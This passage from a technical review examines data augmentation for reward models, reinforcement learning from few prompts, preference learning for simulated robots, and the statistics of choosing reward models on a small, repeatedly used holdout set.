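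The resulting reward models lost less accuracy on average than ordinary ones or RRM when a language model made test responses wordier, repeated harmful phrases, or capitalised or misspelled harmful words, though capitalisation was a partial exception. Training did not target these kinds of change, so the test reaches the third level. On unaltered test pairs, accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other, a net loss of three and nine pairs respectively out of 512. REFORM seems to make a reward model more robust to altered responses without making it better at ordinary comparisons. Policies trained or selected with it were slightly less harmful when evaluated with Gemini, but their responses were not consistently more varied.

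### Extending the closest pairs

Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon (2026), in *MARS*, keep to paraphrasing but choose which pairs to paraphrase. Before each pass over the data, the program calculates every pair's margin Δ, the better response's score minus the worse one's. It then divides a fixed budget of paraphrases so that pair i receives the share

exp(−τ|Δᵢ|) / Σⱼ exp(−τ|Δⱼ|),

where τ controls how strongly the budget favours close pairs. With τ = 1 and three pairs whose margins are 0, 1 and 3, a budget of 100 paraphrases splits into about 70, 26 and 4.

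The justification comes from the curvature of the loss, which measures how much a pair constrains the model's weights. For the standard loss, the curvature with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability that the better response is preferred. It falls from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to 0.045 at a margin of 3.

That argument assumes the labels are correct, but they are least reliable for close pairs. The 700,000-pair dataset used for RRM excludes pairs with similar quality scores because they were more likely to have the wrong label. Paraphrasing adds to that risk. The formula also has the odd effect of giving a pair that the model gets badly wrong (Δ = −3) as few paraphrases as one that it gets confidently right, because it uses the absolute value of the margin.

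REFORM makes the opposite choice to MARS and augments the 5% of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly with the most confidence, citing earlier evidence that these pairs influence training the most. The two choices may be compatible, because REFORM changes a response until the reward model fails and so benefits from starting with a reliable label, while MARS doesn't change the meaning and so needs pairs that are already difficult.

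In tests on public datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found higher accuracy on preference pairs and better policies than when they spread the paraphrases evenly. A revised version of *MARS* (2026) also accounts for how much the two responses differ in meaning, and reports improvements on RewardBench and AlpacaEval.

### Making new pairs without text

Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, ran the experiments closest in size to a small human-labelled set. They started with 1,000 pairs and also tried as few as 100. Their method, LENS, works on the embedding of each response. It uses a variational autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress an embedding into a short list of numbers and rebuild it. LENS adds random noise to the compressed version, rebuilds the embedding, and gives the result the same good or bad label as the original response.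 A small scoring network trains on the original and new embeddings together.

Tao and colleagues prove that a new pair keeps most of the original pair's margin if the noise and the reconstruction error are small. The guarantee is weakest for pairs with a small original margin, where a slight reduction can reverse which response is preferred. The new pairs contain no text for a person to check.

Each reward model chose the best of 16 responses, and a stronger reward model scored the choices. On a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the average score was 1.43 with the original 1,000 pairs and 2.20 with eightfold augmentation. When a language model wrote new responses and another reward model labelled them, the average was at most 1.93, and the process took 3.6 hours instead of 0.2. Adding noise directly to the embeddings raised the score only to 1.46, so the gain depends on the network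 having learned which variations are realistic.

The prompts were new but came from the same dataset, and the judge was a reward model that may share some of the same biases. The researchers also trained one language model on responses chosen with LENS and another on responses chosen with the text-based method. GPT-4 preferred the LENS-trained model in 61% of comparisons.

The table compares the five methods by the size of their original data and the tests they reached.

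| Method | Original pairs | Tests of the reward model | Tests of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | 700,000 | Another dataset (level 4) | Best-of-n and training |
| Crome | About 60,000 | Another dataset and unseen alterations (levels 3 and 4) | Best-of-n |
| REFORM | 42,537 and about 74,000 | Unseen alterations (level 3) | Best-of-n and training |
| MARS | Public datasets such as PKU-SafeRLHF | Another dataset (level 4) | Training |
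| LENS | 1,000, with trials from 100 to 50,000 | Only through the responses chosen | Best-of-n and training |

Models judged the policies for RRM, Crome, REFORM and LENS, so none of those four fully reached the fifth level, which requires human judgement.

### Counterfactual edits in earlier text classifiers

Similar edits produced mixed results in earlier research on text classifiers. In 2019, Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton asked people to reverse the sentiment of film reviews with as few changes as possible. Researchers call the result counterfactually augmented data. Classifiers trained only on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, and training on both largely solved this.

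The benefit did not reliably extend to other datasets. In 2020, William Huang, Haokun Liu and Samuel Bowman studied classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. They found that classifiers trained with edited examples generalised no better than those trained with the same amount of ordinary data. Nitish Joshi and He He later suggested that this happens because editors change only some of the features that matter, so a classifier can learn to neglect the others. If editors make reviews negative by replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful", the classifier learns about adjectives but may miss the complaint in "I left after twenty minutes".

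Crome shows the reverse pattern, with no gain on data from its own source and large gains elsewhere. Naming five attributes for each prompt may help, because the edits then cover more of what makes a response good than one person's quickest change would.

However, RewardBench partly resembles the new training pairs. RRM gained most on Chat Hard, where some of the losing responses answer a slightly different request, much like RRM's off-topic responses. The benchmark's code pairs match working programs with versions that have a bug, much as Crome pairs good responses with versions that have one fault. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the edits resembling the test, as it did with the film reviews.

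The newer studies also lack Huang, Liu and Bowman's comparison with an equal amount of ordinary data. Crome's training set was enlarged by about the same factor as RRM's, so size alone doesn't explain why Crome did better. But the researchers didn't compare Crome with a model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, whether labelled by people or by Gemini.

LENS comes closest to such a comparison. With 100 original pairs, fourfold augmentation raised the best-of-16 score from 0.68 to 0.93. In the main experiment, 1,000 real pairs without augmentation scored 1.43, so the synthetic pairs provided about a third of the gain from collecting 900 more real pairs. At the everyday-chat prices in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, those 900 pairs would cost between $90 and $630.

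## Reinforcement learning from few prompts or few preference labels

Training a reward model on fifty preference pairs reuses the same hundred responses on every pass, so developers look for ways to alter them. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses each time it is given a prompt. Fifty prompts with eight responses each yield 400 scored responses on one pass and 400 different ones on the next. A small set of prompts can therefore support a lot of training, as long as the responses to a prompt receive different rewards.

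### When a prompt stops being useful

Suppose an automatic check gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the training signal for response i is its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight responses are right, the right ones each have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, and training makes the right ones more likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the prompt provides no training signal. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) tries to recover a signal from these groups of responses by using differences in the reasoning behind the answers.

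If a policy solves a prompt with probability p, the chance that eight responses include both right and wrong ones is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% when p is 0.5, 57% when p is 0.9, and 8% when p is 0.99. Sampling 32 responses instead of eight raises the chance at p = 0.99 to about 28%, but takes four times the compute.

Prompts can quickly stop being useful for training. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 12,000 mathematics problems, with eight responses to each. The share of problems with eight right answers rose from almost zero to over half within 50 updates, then settled at around 75%, leaving only about 3,000 useful problems. Far fewer problems, about 5%, were lost because the model never solved them.

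A learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so nearly every prompt yields some signal. But when all eight responses are about equally good, the differences between their scores are mostly error, and dividing by their small standard deviation magnifies that error.

The most extreme case is training on one prompt. In 2025, Yiping Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single mathematics problem, and its accuracy on the benchmark MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on about 1,200 problems did no better. A model can't learn the mathematics in 500 problems from one other problem, so the training must mainly have brought out what the model could already do. The researchers estimated that learning the right answer format accounted for all but 8.6 points of the gain. The test problems weren't used in this stage of training, but they have been public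 since 2021, so the model may have been trained on some of them earlier.

### What changing a prompt can add

Rewording a prompt helps only if it changes how often the policy succeeds. Suppose a policy solves a problem 99% of the time as originally worded and 80% of the time when the wording is full of typos. The chance that a group of eight attempts is useful, meaning it contains both successes and failures, rises from 8% to 83%. The policy then learns to cope with typos, which may be worthwhile, but it practises mathematics it already knows.

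If a policy never solves a problem because it hasn't learned the method, it will seldom solve a paraphrase of that problem. Adding a hint is more useful than paraphrasing because it makes some successes possible.

When the reward is an automatic check against a stored answer, perturbations that damage a prompt can train the policy to ignore what the prompt says. If a typo turns 30 days into 3, the stored answer is wrong for the new prompt. A policy that reads the new prompt correctly will fail every time, so the group of sampled responses yields no training signal and does no harm. But if the policy has memorised the original problem and sometimes gives the old answer, training rewards those responses.

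### Joining solved problems into harder ones

Xu and colleagues make solved problems useful again by joining them in pairs, so that the policy needs the answer to one before it can solve the other. A language model does this in three steps:

1. Turn one problem into a definition. The equation |2n − 7| = 3 has two solutions that add up to 7, so X stands for their sum.
2. Replace a number in the other problem with a letter. In the paper's example, a 1 in an algebraic expression becomes Y.
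3. Add a sentence that links the letters, in this case that Y is 6 less than X.

The joined problem has the same correct answer as the second problem, so nobody has to work out a new one. If a policy solves each problem 90% of the time, and its successes are independent, it solves the joined problem 81% of the time. The chance that all eight responses are right falls from 43% to 19%.

The researchers joined the 12,000 problems into about 199,000 pairs. They compared training on the originals, on 12,000 joined problems, and on the full joined set, with the same number of updates each time. The table shows average percentage accuracy over six benchmarks. Four test competition mathematics, and the other two, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, cover science and other subjects.

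| Qwen3 model | Original problems | 12,000 joined | 199,000 joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 28.1 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
| 8B | 31.2 | 33.6 | 34.9 |
| 14B | 37.5 | 40.9 | 41.8 |
| 30B (mixture of experts) | 29.2 | 40.7 | 39.7 |

Training on 12,000 joined problems was enough to produce most of the gain, so it doesn't depend on having a larger training set. The 11.5-point gain for the largest model is less convincing than it looks. That model did worse than the 14B one after training on the original problems, so its baseline run may have gone badly.

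None of the test problems were joined versions of training problems. However, several of the benchmarks were public before Qwen3 came out in 2025, so the models may have seen test items in earlier training. That could raise every score in the table, but there is no obvious reason for it to favour the joined problems.

The 4B model also went through several control runs.

| Training data | Average accuracy (%) |
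|---|---|
| Original problems | 28.1 |
| 12,000 joined problems | 30.3 |
| The same pairs of problems, placed side by side without a link | 24.8 |
| Joined problems with the value of X supplied | 28.0 |
| Problems joined from only about 1,000 originals | 28.0 |

Longer prompts alone therefore made the model worse. The policy has to work out X itself, so it practises a step that the reward never checks directly. Only 0.43% of the analysed responses reached the right final answer with the wrong X.

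The last row is the most relevant for a developer with few prompts. About 1,000 problems, once joined, did as well as 12,000 separate ones. But the researchers didn't train a model on those 1,000 problems without joining them, so it's unclear how much joining helped and how much 1,000 problems would have achieved anyway. Variety in the final problem also mattered, presumably because the reward depends only on the final answer. Drawing the final problem from all 12,000 problems gave 31.4%, compared with 29.2% when drawing it from random sets of 20.

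Joining also helped when every available problem was too easy. The researchers took a partly trained model and kept only the 7,200 problems it always solved. Sampling up to 32 responses per problem to find a wrong one raised the model's average from 22.2% to 22.6%. Joining the problems, with eight responses each, raised it to 24.9%.

### Reworded problems against new ones

Xu and colleagues also trained the 4B model on other augmented datasets, with the same set size and number of updates. The original problems gave an average of 28.1%. SAND-Math, in which a language model writes new problems, raised the average slightly to 29.0%. The average fell to 23.4% with MathForge, which reformulates single problems and also changes the training objective, and to 22.8% with MetaMath, which rewords and restates existing problems.

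This is close to a test of paraphrased against new prompts at equal training, but the datasets also differ in difficulty, and a language model that rewrites a problem can get the answer wrong. So the 6-point gap between SAND-Math and MetaMath can't all be due to wording.

*RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) tested variety more cleanly. The researchers had a language model write programs that each generate one type of puzzle and check the answers. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 16,000 puzzles each, varying the number of puzzle types and the number of examples per type.

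| Types of puzzle | Puzzles of each type | Accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40 | 75.2 |
| 100 | 160 | 69.9 |
| 25 | 640 | 71.2 |

The model scored 65.9% before this training. Having 400 types was clearly best, but 25 did slightly better than 100, so more variety didn't always help. Each row is a single training run. Puzzles of the same type differ more than paraphrases do, because each has new numbers and a new answer. If more puzzles of the same type are a poor substitute for new types, paraphrases are likely to be worse.

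The training data was not fully independent of the benchmark. He and colleagues chose the puzzle topics by showing a language model one problem from each part of BIG-Bench Hard and asking it for keywords. The test problems were not in the training set, but a model trained on 400 types had probably practised more of the skills that the benchmark tests.

The effect of prompt choice also depends on the task. In *Where and What to Reward* (2026), policies improved at mathematics and code by similar amounts whether they trained on mathematics prompts or on chat prompts with a reward model. In open-ended writing, policies trained with a reward model had a length-adjusted win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 of 34.3% when all the training prompts were mathematics, 54.0% when half were chat, and 61.2% when all were chat. Rewording the mathematics prompts would not have supplied the open-ended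 requests that raised the win rate.

### Training with varied personas

Some perturbations are meant to make a policy more consistent rather than more capable. A persona is an instruction such as "You are a carpenter" placed before the user's question. It should not affect the answer to a mathematics problem, but it often does. *PerMix-RLVR* (Oh, Oh and colleagues, 2026) added a random persona to every training prompt and left the automatic check unchanged.

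Their theory explains why this should narrow the gap between personas. Let μ be the policy's accuracy under some persona before training, and let w = e^(1/λ), where λ is the price of moving away from the starting policy. The ideal trained policy makes every right response w times more likely relative to every wrong one, so its accuracy is

wμ / (wμ + 1 − μ).

With w = 10, a persona with 30% accuracy rises to 81%, and one with 50% accuracy rises to 91%. The weaker persona gains more, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10. If the policy never succeeds under a persona, its accuracy stays at zero.

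Oh and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on the harder problems in MATH500 with 16 personas that were not in the training set. The table gives accuracy in percent and, in the last column, a score out of 5 for staying in character during role play.

| Training | Worst persona | Best persona | Average | Role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 46.0 | 42.5 | 3.19 |
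| Imitating worked solutions, varied personas | 33.0 | 35.3 | 34.2 | 2.88 |
| Reinforcement learning, no personas | 34.0 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 3.06 |
| Reinforcement learning, varied personas | 41.0 | 48.6 | 47.1 | 3.41 |

Varied personas raised the worst result by 7 points, lowered the best by 1 and barely changed the average. The policy didn't get better at mathematics, but it learned to do about equally well under different instructions, which is useful to developers who can't control what users write. Role play also improved, whereas reinforcement learning without personas had made the model worse at it.

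The model trained by imitation had the smallest gap between personas, but its average was 8 points lower than before training. It had to copy GSM8K's written solutions, whereas the reinforcement-learning policies kept their own way of solving problems and learned which attempts worked.

The benefit was less certain in programming. On easy LiveCodeBench tasks, the worst persona's accuracy was 77% of the best persona's after training with personas and 72% after training without them, with the same average accuracy. On medium tasks, the ratio was 36% with personas and 40% without. But the models solved only about 2% of the medium tasks, so that ratio depends on very few answers. As in the other experiments, the test problems were new to this stage of training, but MATH500 was public long before Llama 3.1 and may have been in the model's earlier training data.

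New personas are still the same kind of perturbation as the training ones. In 2024, James Chua and colleagues ran a harder test, using supervised training to make GPT-3.5 Turbo reason the same way whether or not the prompt contained a misleading cue, such as a user's suggestion of an answer. Training on one kind of cue reduced biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks with that cue, and by an average of 37% with other kinds of cue. Consistency training can therefore extend to unfamiliar perturbations, but the effect is much smaller.

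### Twenty-five new videos

Reinforcement learning can also fail when only a few prompts are both new to the model and similar to the test. *Ambient @ EgoLongQA 2026* (Umapathi, 2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions about ten-minute first-person videos. Supervised training on larger models' answers raised its accuracy from 27.1% to 81.4% on 70 videos that were in none of its training data. The model later won its division of the competition.

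Umapathi then tried reinforcement learning with GRPO and found no reproducible gain on held-out videos. The reward was 1 for the right option and 0 otherwise. Umapathi shuffled the options, a sensible perturbation here because always answering C would have scored 63.4% on the original validation questions.

Umapathi suspects the prompts were the problem. The model had already seen most of the competition's videos in supervised training, so the rising reward on those came from memorisation. Reinforcement learning on videos from other sources didn't transfer. Only about 25 videos were both unseen and of the right kind, which Umapathi considers too few.

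That explanation is plausible but untested, since there was no run with more videos. The result doesn't contradict the one-problem experiment. The mathematics model had a lot of unused ability and a format to learn, whereas supervised training had already tripled the video model's accuracy. A small gain would also have been hard to detect, because the standard error is 4.7 points at 81% accuracy on 70 questions.

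### What the number of prompts guarantees

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give a mathematical reason to count prompts and not responses. Suppose a policy trains on m independent prompts, and its accuracy on them is measured with n responses to each. With high probability, its accuracy on new prompts from the same source is at least

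accuracy on the training prompts − (1 + 1/√n) × √(C / 2m),

where C grows with the amount of information in the change to the model's weights. Going from one response per prompt to an unlimited number halves the deduction at most. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves it every time.

The theorem requires independent prompts, so rewordings of one prompt don't count as several. It also needs a very large set of prompts to give a useful bound. With 439,000 to 505,000 prompts and a heavily compressed update to a 4-billion-parameter model, the part of the deduction due to the choice of prompts was 7 to 8 points. With fifty prompts and the same C, it would be more than 600 points, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

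Fifty prompts are much more informative as a test set. If the policy has never trained on them, C drops out of the formula, and a standard bound gives 95% confidence that the policy's true accuracy is at most about 17 percentage points below its measured accuracy. Neither guarantee applies to prompts from a different source.

### Stretching a few preference labels for simulated robots

When reward comes from people's preferences, labels are usually scarcer than prompts. Researchers first studied this problem closely with simulated robots, which can easily generate unlimited unlabelled behaviour. The reward model scores each moment of two short clips and learns to give the preferred clip the higher total.

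Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, made new training pairs from labelled clips by temporal cropping:

1. Take a labelled pair of clips, each 60 time steps long.
2. Choose a random length between 45 and 55 steps.
3. Cut a segment of that length from each clip, with a separate random starting point for each.
4. Give the new pair the old label.

Both segments must be equally long because the reward model adds up scores over time, and a longer segment would have more scores to add. With these settings, one labelled pair has 1,441 possible crops. They overlap heavily and all depend on a single judgement. Removing at most a quarter of each clip limits, but doesn't eliminate, the risk of cutting out the moment that decided the comparison.

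SURF also uses pairs of clips that nobody has compared. If the reward model's confidence about which clip is better exceeds a threshold, its prediction becomes a pseudo-label. SURF crops these pairs too and trains on them alongside the labelled ones. The threshold was 99% or 99.9%, which requires a difference of 4.6 or 6.9 between the clips' total scores. This removes many wrong labels, but training on any wrong predictions that pass the threshold still reinforces the reward model's errors.

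On a task where a robot arm opens a window, SURF needed 400 labels to match a policy trained on the true reward. Its predecessor, PEBBLE, had needed 2,500 in an earlier study. SURF matched policies trained on the true reward on four of six robot-arm tasks. In a walking task with 100 labels, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped, and combining them worked best. Adding random noise to the robot's recorded state made the results worse.

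A program supplied the preferences in these experiments by comparing the clips' true rewards, so the labels were always consistent. The researchers scored each policy on the task it was trained for. The results therefore concern learning one task from fewer labels and don't show whether the reward model would work on another task.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) took cropping further in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, making 20 crops from each labelled pair. They also tried 0, 10 and 100. Cropping usually helped, but 100 crops were not reliably better than 20. This fits the limit on how much reworded copies can add.

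Their method, QPA, mainly changes how clips are chosen for labelling. Earlier methods often selected clips for which several reward models gave conflicting predictions, but many of these showed behaviour that the policy no longer produced. QPA selects clips only from the policy's most recent attempts. Results got worse when the researchers took 20% or 50% of the clips from the robot's whole history instead.

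The table gives some of their results, averaged over five runs. The first three rows are total rewards, and the last two are success rates in percent.

| Task and number of labels | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 |
| Running (cheetah), 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 |
| Walking on four legs, 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 |
| Opening a drawer, 3,000 | 58.4 | 47.0 | 65.0 |
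| Opening a door, 3,000 | 79.6 | 50.0 | 84.4 |

QPA had a higher average than SURF and PEBBLE in all 15 settings that Hu and colleagues tested. SURF did worse than PEBBLE in six of them, although it adds cropping and pseudo-labels to PEBBLE. But results varied widely between runs. On the door task, the standard deviation was about 40 points for both methods, so even a 30-point gap between them is only slightly larger than its standard error. SURF's original gains may not be reliable, but these reruns are too noisy to refute them.

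Hu and colleagues also replaced the program with two people, who labelled 100 pairs of clips of the running robot. QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. The program ranked clips only by forward speed, so it placed a robot sliding along on its back above one standing still, while people would normally prefer the one standing. The robot trained on human labels ran more naturally than the one trained on the program's labels, which sometimes rolled over.

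## Choosing reward models on a small holdout and predicting the trained policy

Before training a policy, developers often have several reward models that differ in their data, settings or starting model. They usually score them all on the holdout set and keep the one with the highest score. But that score may be highest by chance, and even the most accurate reward model may not produce the best policy.

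### The luckiest of twenty

Suppose twenty reward models all have a true accuracy of 80% and make their errors independently. On fifty holdout pairs, each score has a standard error of 5.7 points, so the highest of the twenty scores is on average about 90%, nearly two standard errors above the models' true accuracy.

Adding nine rewordings of each pair hardly changes this. With ρ = 0.8, the standard error is 5.1 points and the winner still scores roughly 90%, whereas the winner on 500 independent pairs would score about 83%. A developer who treats the 500 related rows as independent will calculate an interval of 87% to 93% for the winner, which excludes its true score.

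If the models are equally good, luck distorts only the reported score, but if they differ, it can also decide which one the developer keeps. Suppose one of the twenty has a true accuracy of 85% and the others 80%. On fifty pairs, the better model scores highest only about one time in five, and testing on ten wordings of each pair barely improves its chances. On 500 independent pairs, it scores highest about four times in five.

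Assuming independent errors exaggerates the problem. Reward models with the same starting model or training data tend to fail on the same pairs, so a lucky draw of pairs raises all their scores. If any two models' results on the same pair have a correlation of 0.6, the winner's score is inflated by about 6 points instead of 10. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers this as one reason test sets stay reliable under repeated use better than theory predicts.

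The simplest correction is to score the winning reward model again on pairs that were not used to choose it. With fifty such pairs, the standard error is still 5.7 points, but the estimate is no longer biased upwards.

### Learning the answers from the scores

Developers usually look at a reward model's score, change something and try again, so each new model depends on how earlier ones scored on the same holdout.

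Repeatedly using a small holdout to choose reward models can, in principle, make the holdout score badly misleading. Suppose a program guesses all fifty labels at random, receives its score, and repeats this 100 times. It then reverses every set of guesses that scored below 50% and takes a majority vote on each pair. The result scores about 87% on the holdout and 50% on new pairs. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) notes that this kind of attack can inflate accuracy in proportion to √(i/N), where i is the number of scores seen and N is the size of the test set. Nobody builds reward models this way, but keeping every change that raises the score exploits the same information less efficiently.

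In practice, large benchmarks have stayed reliable despite heavy use. When researchers collected new test images for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), differences between the old and new images largely explain these drops. The models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting from the choice of settings in about 60% of tuning runs, and some in the rest.

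Fifty preference pairs offer much less protection against overfitting from reuse than ImageNet's test set of 50,000 images. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) also argues that having many possible labels makes this kind of overfitting harder, and a preference pair has only two. None of these studies tested preference holdouts, so the greater risk is inferred from their size and number of labels.

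### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to keep using one holdout safely. The developer never sees it. A program called Thresholdout answers questions about it as follows:

1. Calculate the model's accuracy on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the gap is below a threshold, give the training accuracy as the answer. A little random noise blurs the threshold.
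3. If the gap is larger, answer with the holdout accuracy plus random noise, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

With a threshold of 4 points, if a model scores 82% in training and 80% on the holdout, the program returns 82%, and the developer learns only that the two scores are close. If a model scores 95% in training and 80% on the holdout, the program returns a figure near 80%, which reveals the overfitting and uses one unit of budget. Answers of the first kind reveal so little about the holdout that the program can safely answer a huge number of questions, as long as few of them expose overfitting.

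The guarantee requires independently drawn examples, so reworded copies don't count towards the size of the holdout. For twenty models, answers within 10 points of the truth, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 1.1 million pairs. Its constants are probably very cautious, but fifty pairs are too few in any case. With so few, chance alone often produces a gap of 6 points, so the threshold would have to be so wide that only gross overfitting would exceed it.

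Drawing a new holdout for every model is safer and, at this scale, requires fewer pairs in total. A formula in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives about 335 pairs per model for the same accuracy and confidence, or 6,700 for all twenty. If the developer fixes the twenty models in advance, one set of 335 is enough.

A less demanding precaution is to reveal less about the holdout results. In a second method from Dwork and colleagues, the developer may ask only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model reaches 90% accuracy, and the answers stop after a set number of yeses. With a limit of two, at most 191 sequences of answers are possible before the twentieth question, so reuse can multiply the chance of a false pass on that question by at most 191. On 500 independent pairs, a model with a true accuracy of 80%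 has about a one in a billion chance of scoring at least 90%, which is still negligible when multiplied by 191. On 50 pairs the chance is already 5%, and multiplying it by 191 gives more than 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests keeping several test sets and demoting each one to a validation set after use. A developer with a small preference holdout can do this by labelling data in batches, then tuning on the old batch and keeping the new one for a final check.

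### Rewording a used holdout

Rewording an old holdout doesn't remove most of the luck that helped the winning reward model score best on it, because most of that luck came from the labels and the underlying questions, which stay the same. Rewording only ensures that no model has adapted to the exact text.

When a model leads by luck, it keeps on average a fraction ρ of that lead on new wordings, where ρ is the intra-cluster correlation. The table continues the example of twenty equally good models, in which the winner scored 90%.

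| What the developer tests the winner on | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The same fifty pairs | 90% | 90% |
| One new wording of each pair | 83% | 88% |
| Fifty new pairs | 80% | 80% |

At ρ = 0.8, a score of 88% on fresh rewordings seems to confirm that the winner is good, but 8 of those points are still luck. The random-guessing program would score 87% on every rewording because it memorises labels by item. New wordings can expose a model that relies on exact phrasing, but they mostly hide the fact that the holdout has been reused. These figures are calculated, and no experiment appears to have compared a reworded, previously used preference holdout with a fresh one.

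### A weak link between accuracy and the policy

Even a perfect measurement of a reward model's ranking accuracy does not settle how good the trained policy will be. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested the connection between accuracy and policy quality with ten reward models, all built from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model but each trained with a different share of the labels reversed. They used each model in turn as the gold standard, in place of human judgement, and the other nine as imperfect reward models, which gave ninety combinations.

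For each combination they optimised a policy with the imperfect reward and compared it with one optimised directly with the gold standard. The measure of success was

improvement with the imperfect reward / improvement with the gold reward,

where the gold standard judges both improvements. They used best-of-n with 1,280 responses per prompt, and also PPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

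The rank correlation between reward model accuracy and success was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Calling this weak, as the paper does, is a slight overstatement, but reward models with similar accuracy did lead to quite different policies. As optimisation continued, the gold reward kept rising in some cases and fell in others.

Those figures come from 2,733 prompts, so sampling error was small. If the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points, measuring them on fifty pairs adds a standard error of 5.7 points, which would reduce a correlation of 0.75 to about 0.43. Using ten wordings of each pair would raise it only to 0.46, whereas using 200 independent pairs would raise it to 0.61.

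The most informative test pairs for best-of-n matched a middling response with a poor one. For PPO, they matched an excellent response with a middling one, presumably because PPO pushes the policy further towards high-quality responses. The subject of the pairs also mattered for best-of-n, where accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with success on mathematics prompts. Under PPO, the correlation was only 0.15.

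Sampling the test responses from the policy did not consistently help. This may be because the ten reward models differed only in label noise, which probably harms accuracy on all kinds of response. Sampling from the policy could matter more when the reward models differ in the kinds of response they were trained on.

### The spread of the scores

Ranking accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are, but reinforcement learning depends on those gaps. Training updates the policy based on differences between the rewards for its own responses. If a reward model ranks three responses perfectly but scores them 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, the policy has almost nothing to learn from.

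In their study of reward models as teachers, Razin and colleagues measured this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores given to responses sampled from the policy for one prompt. They proved that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Dividing the variance by eight therefore doubles this minimum time, even if the reward model is perfectly accurate. Multiplying all scores by a constant also changes the variance, so comparing models fairly requires putting their scores on the same scale first.

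The researchers tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with a strong reward model as the gold standard. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and other models' responses. They made a sixth by moving the gold standard's scores closer together without changing any ranking. The table shows four of the six.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
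|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' responses. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was 0.94. The experiment used only six reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about ordinary reward models, but the result does show that high accuracy alone does not ensure that the policy improves quickly.

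A wide spread of rewards is not enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the widest spread increased that model's own reward the most, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise correspondingly. The best reward model also varied between policies. The spread does not matter for best-of-n, because only the ranking determines which response is selected.

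A developer can measure the spread of a reward model's scores without human labels by sampling several responses per prompt from the policy and scoring them. Even a team with only fifty labelled pairs can therefore measure it on thousands of prompts. This is especially useful after training with a consistency penalty, which can push the scores of different responses closer together.

### Larger benchmarks and human votes

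Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to predict how well a reward model performs in use. About 70% of its prompts are unpublished questions from real chatbot users, and they checked all the prompts for overlap with twenty common benchmarks. Without these precautions, a reward model might do well both on the test and in use simply because it had already seen the same questions.

The RewardBench 2 paper used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on seven tasks. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and its average performance on these tasks was 0.87. The models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. It is harder to use the score to choose among a few similar candidates.

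The results were less simple for reinforcement learning, where the researchers used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO. Reward models with very low benchmark scores tended to produce poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. The policy performed much worse when its reward model came from a different line of models or had trained on different kinds of prompt, even if the reward model's benchmark score was high. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own setup instead of using the model itself.

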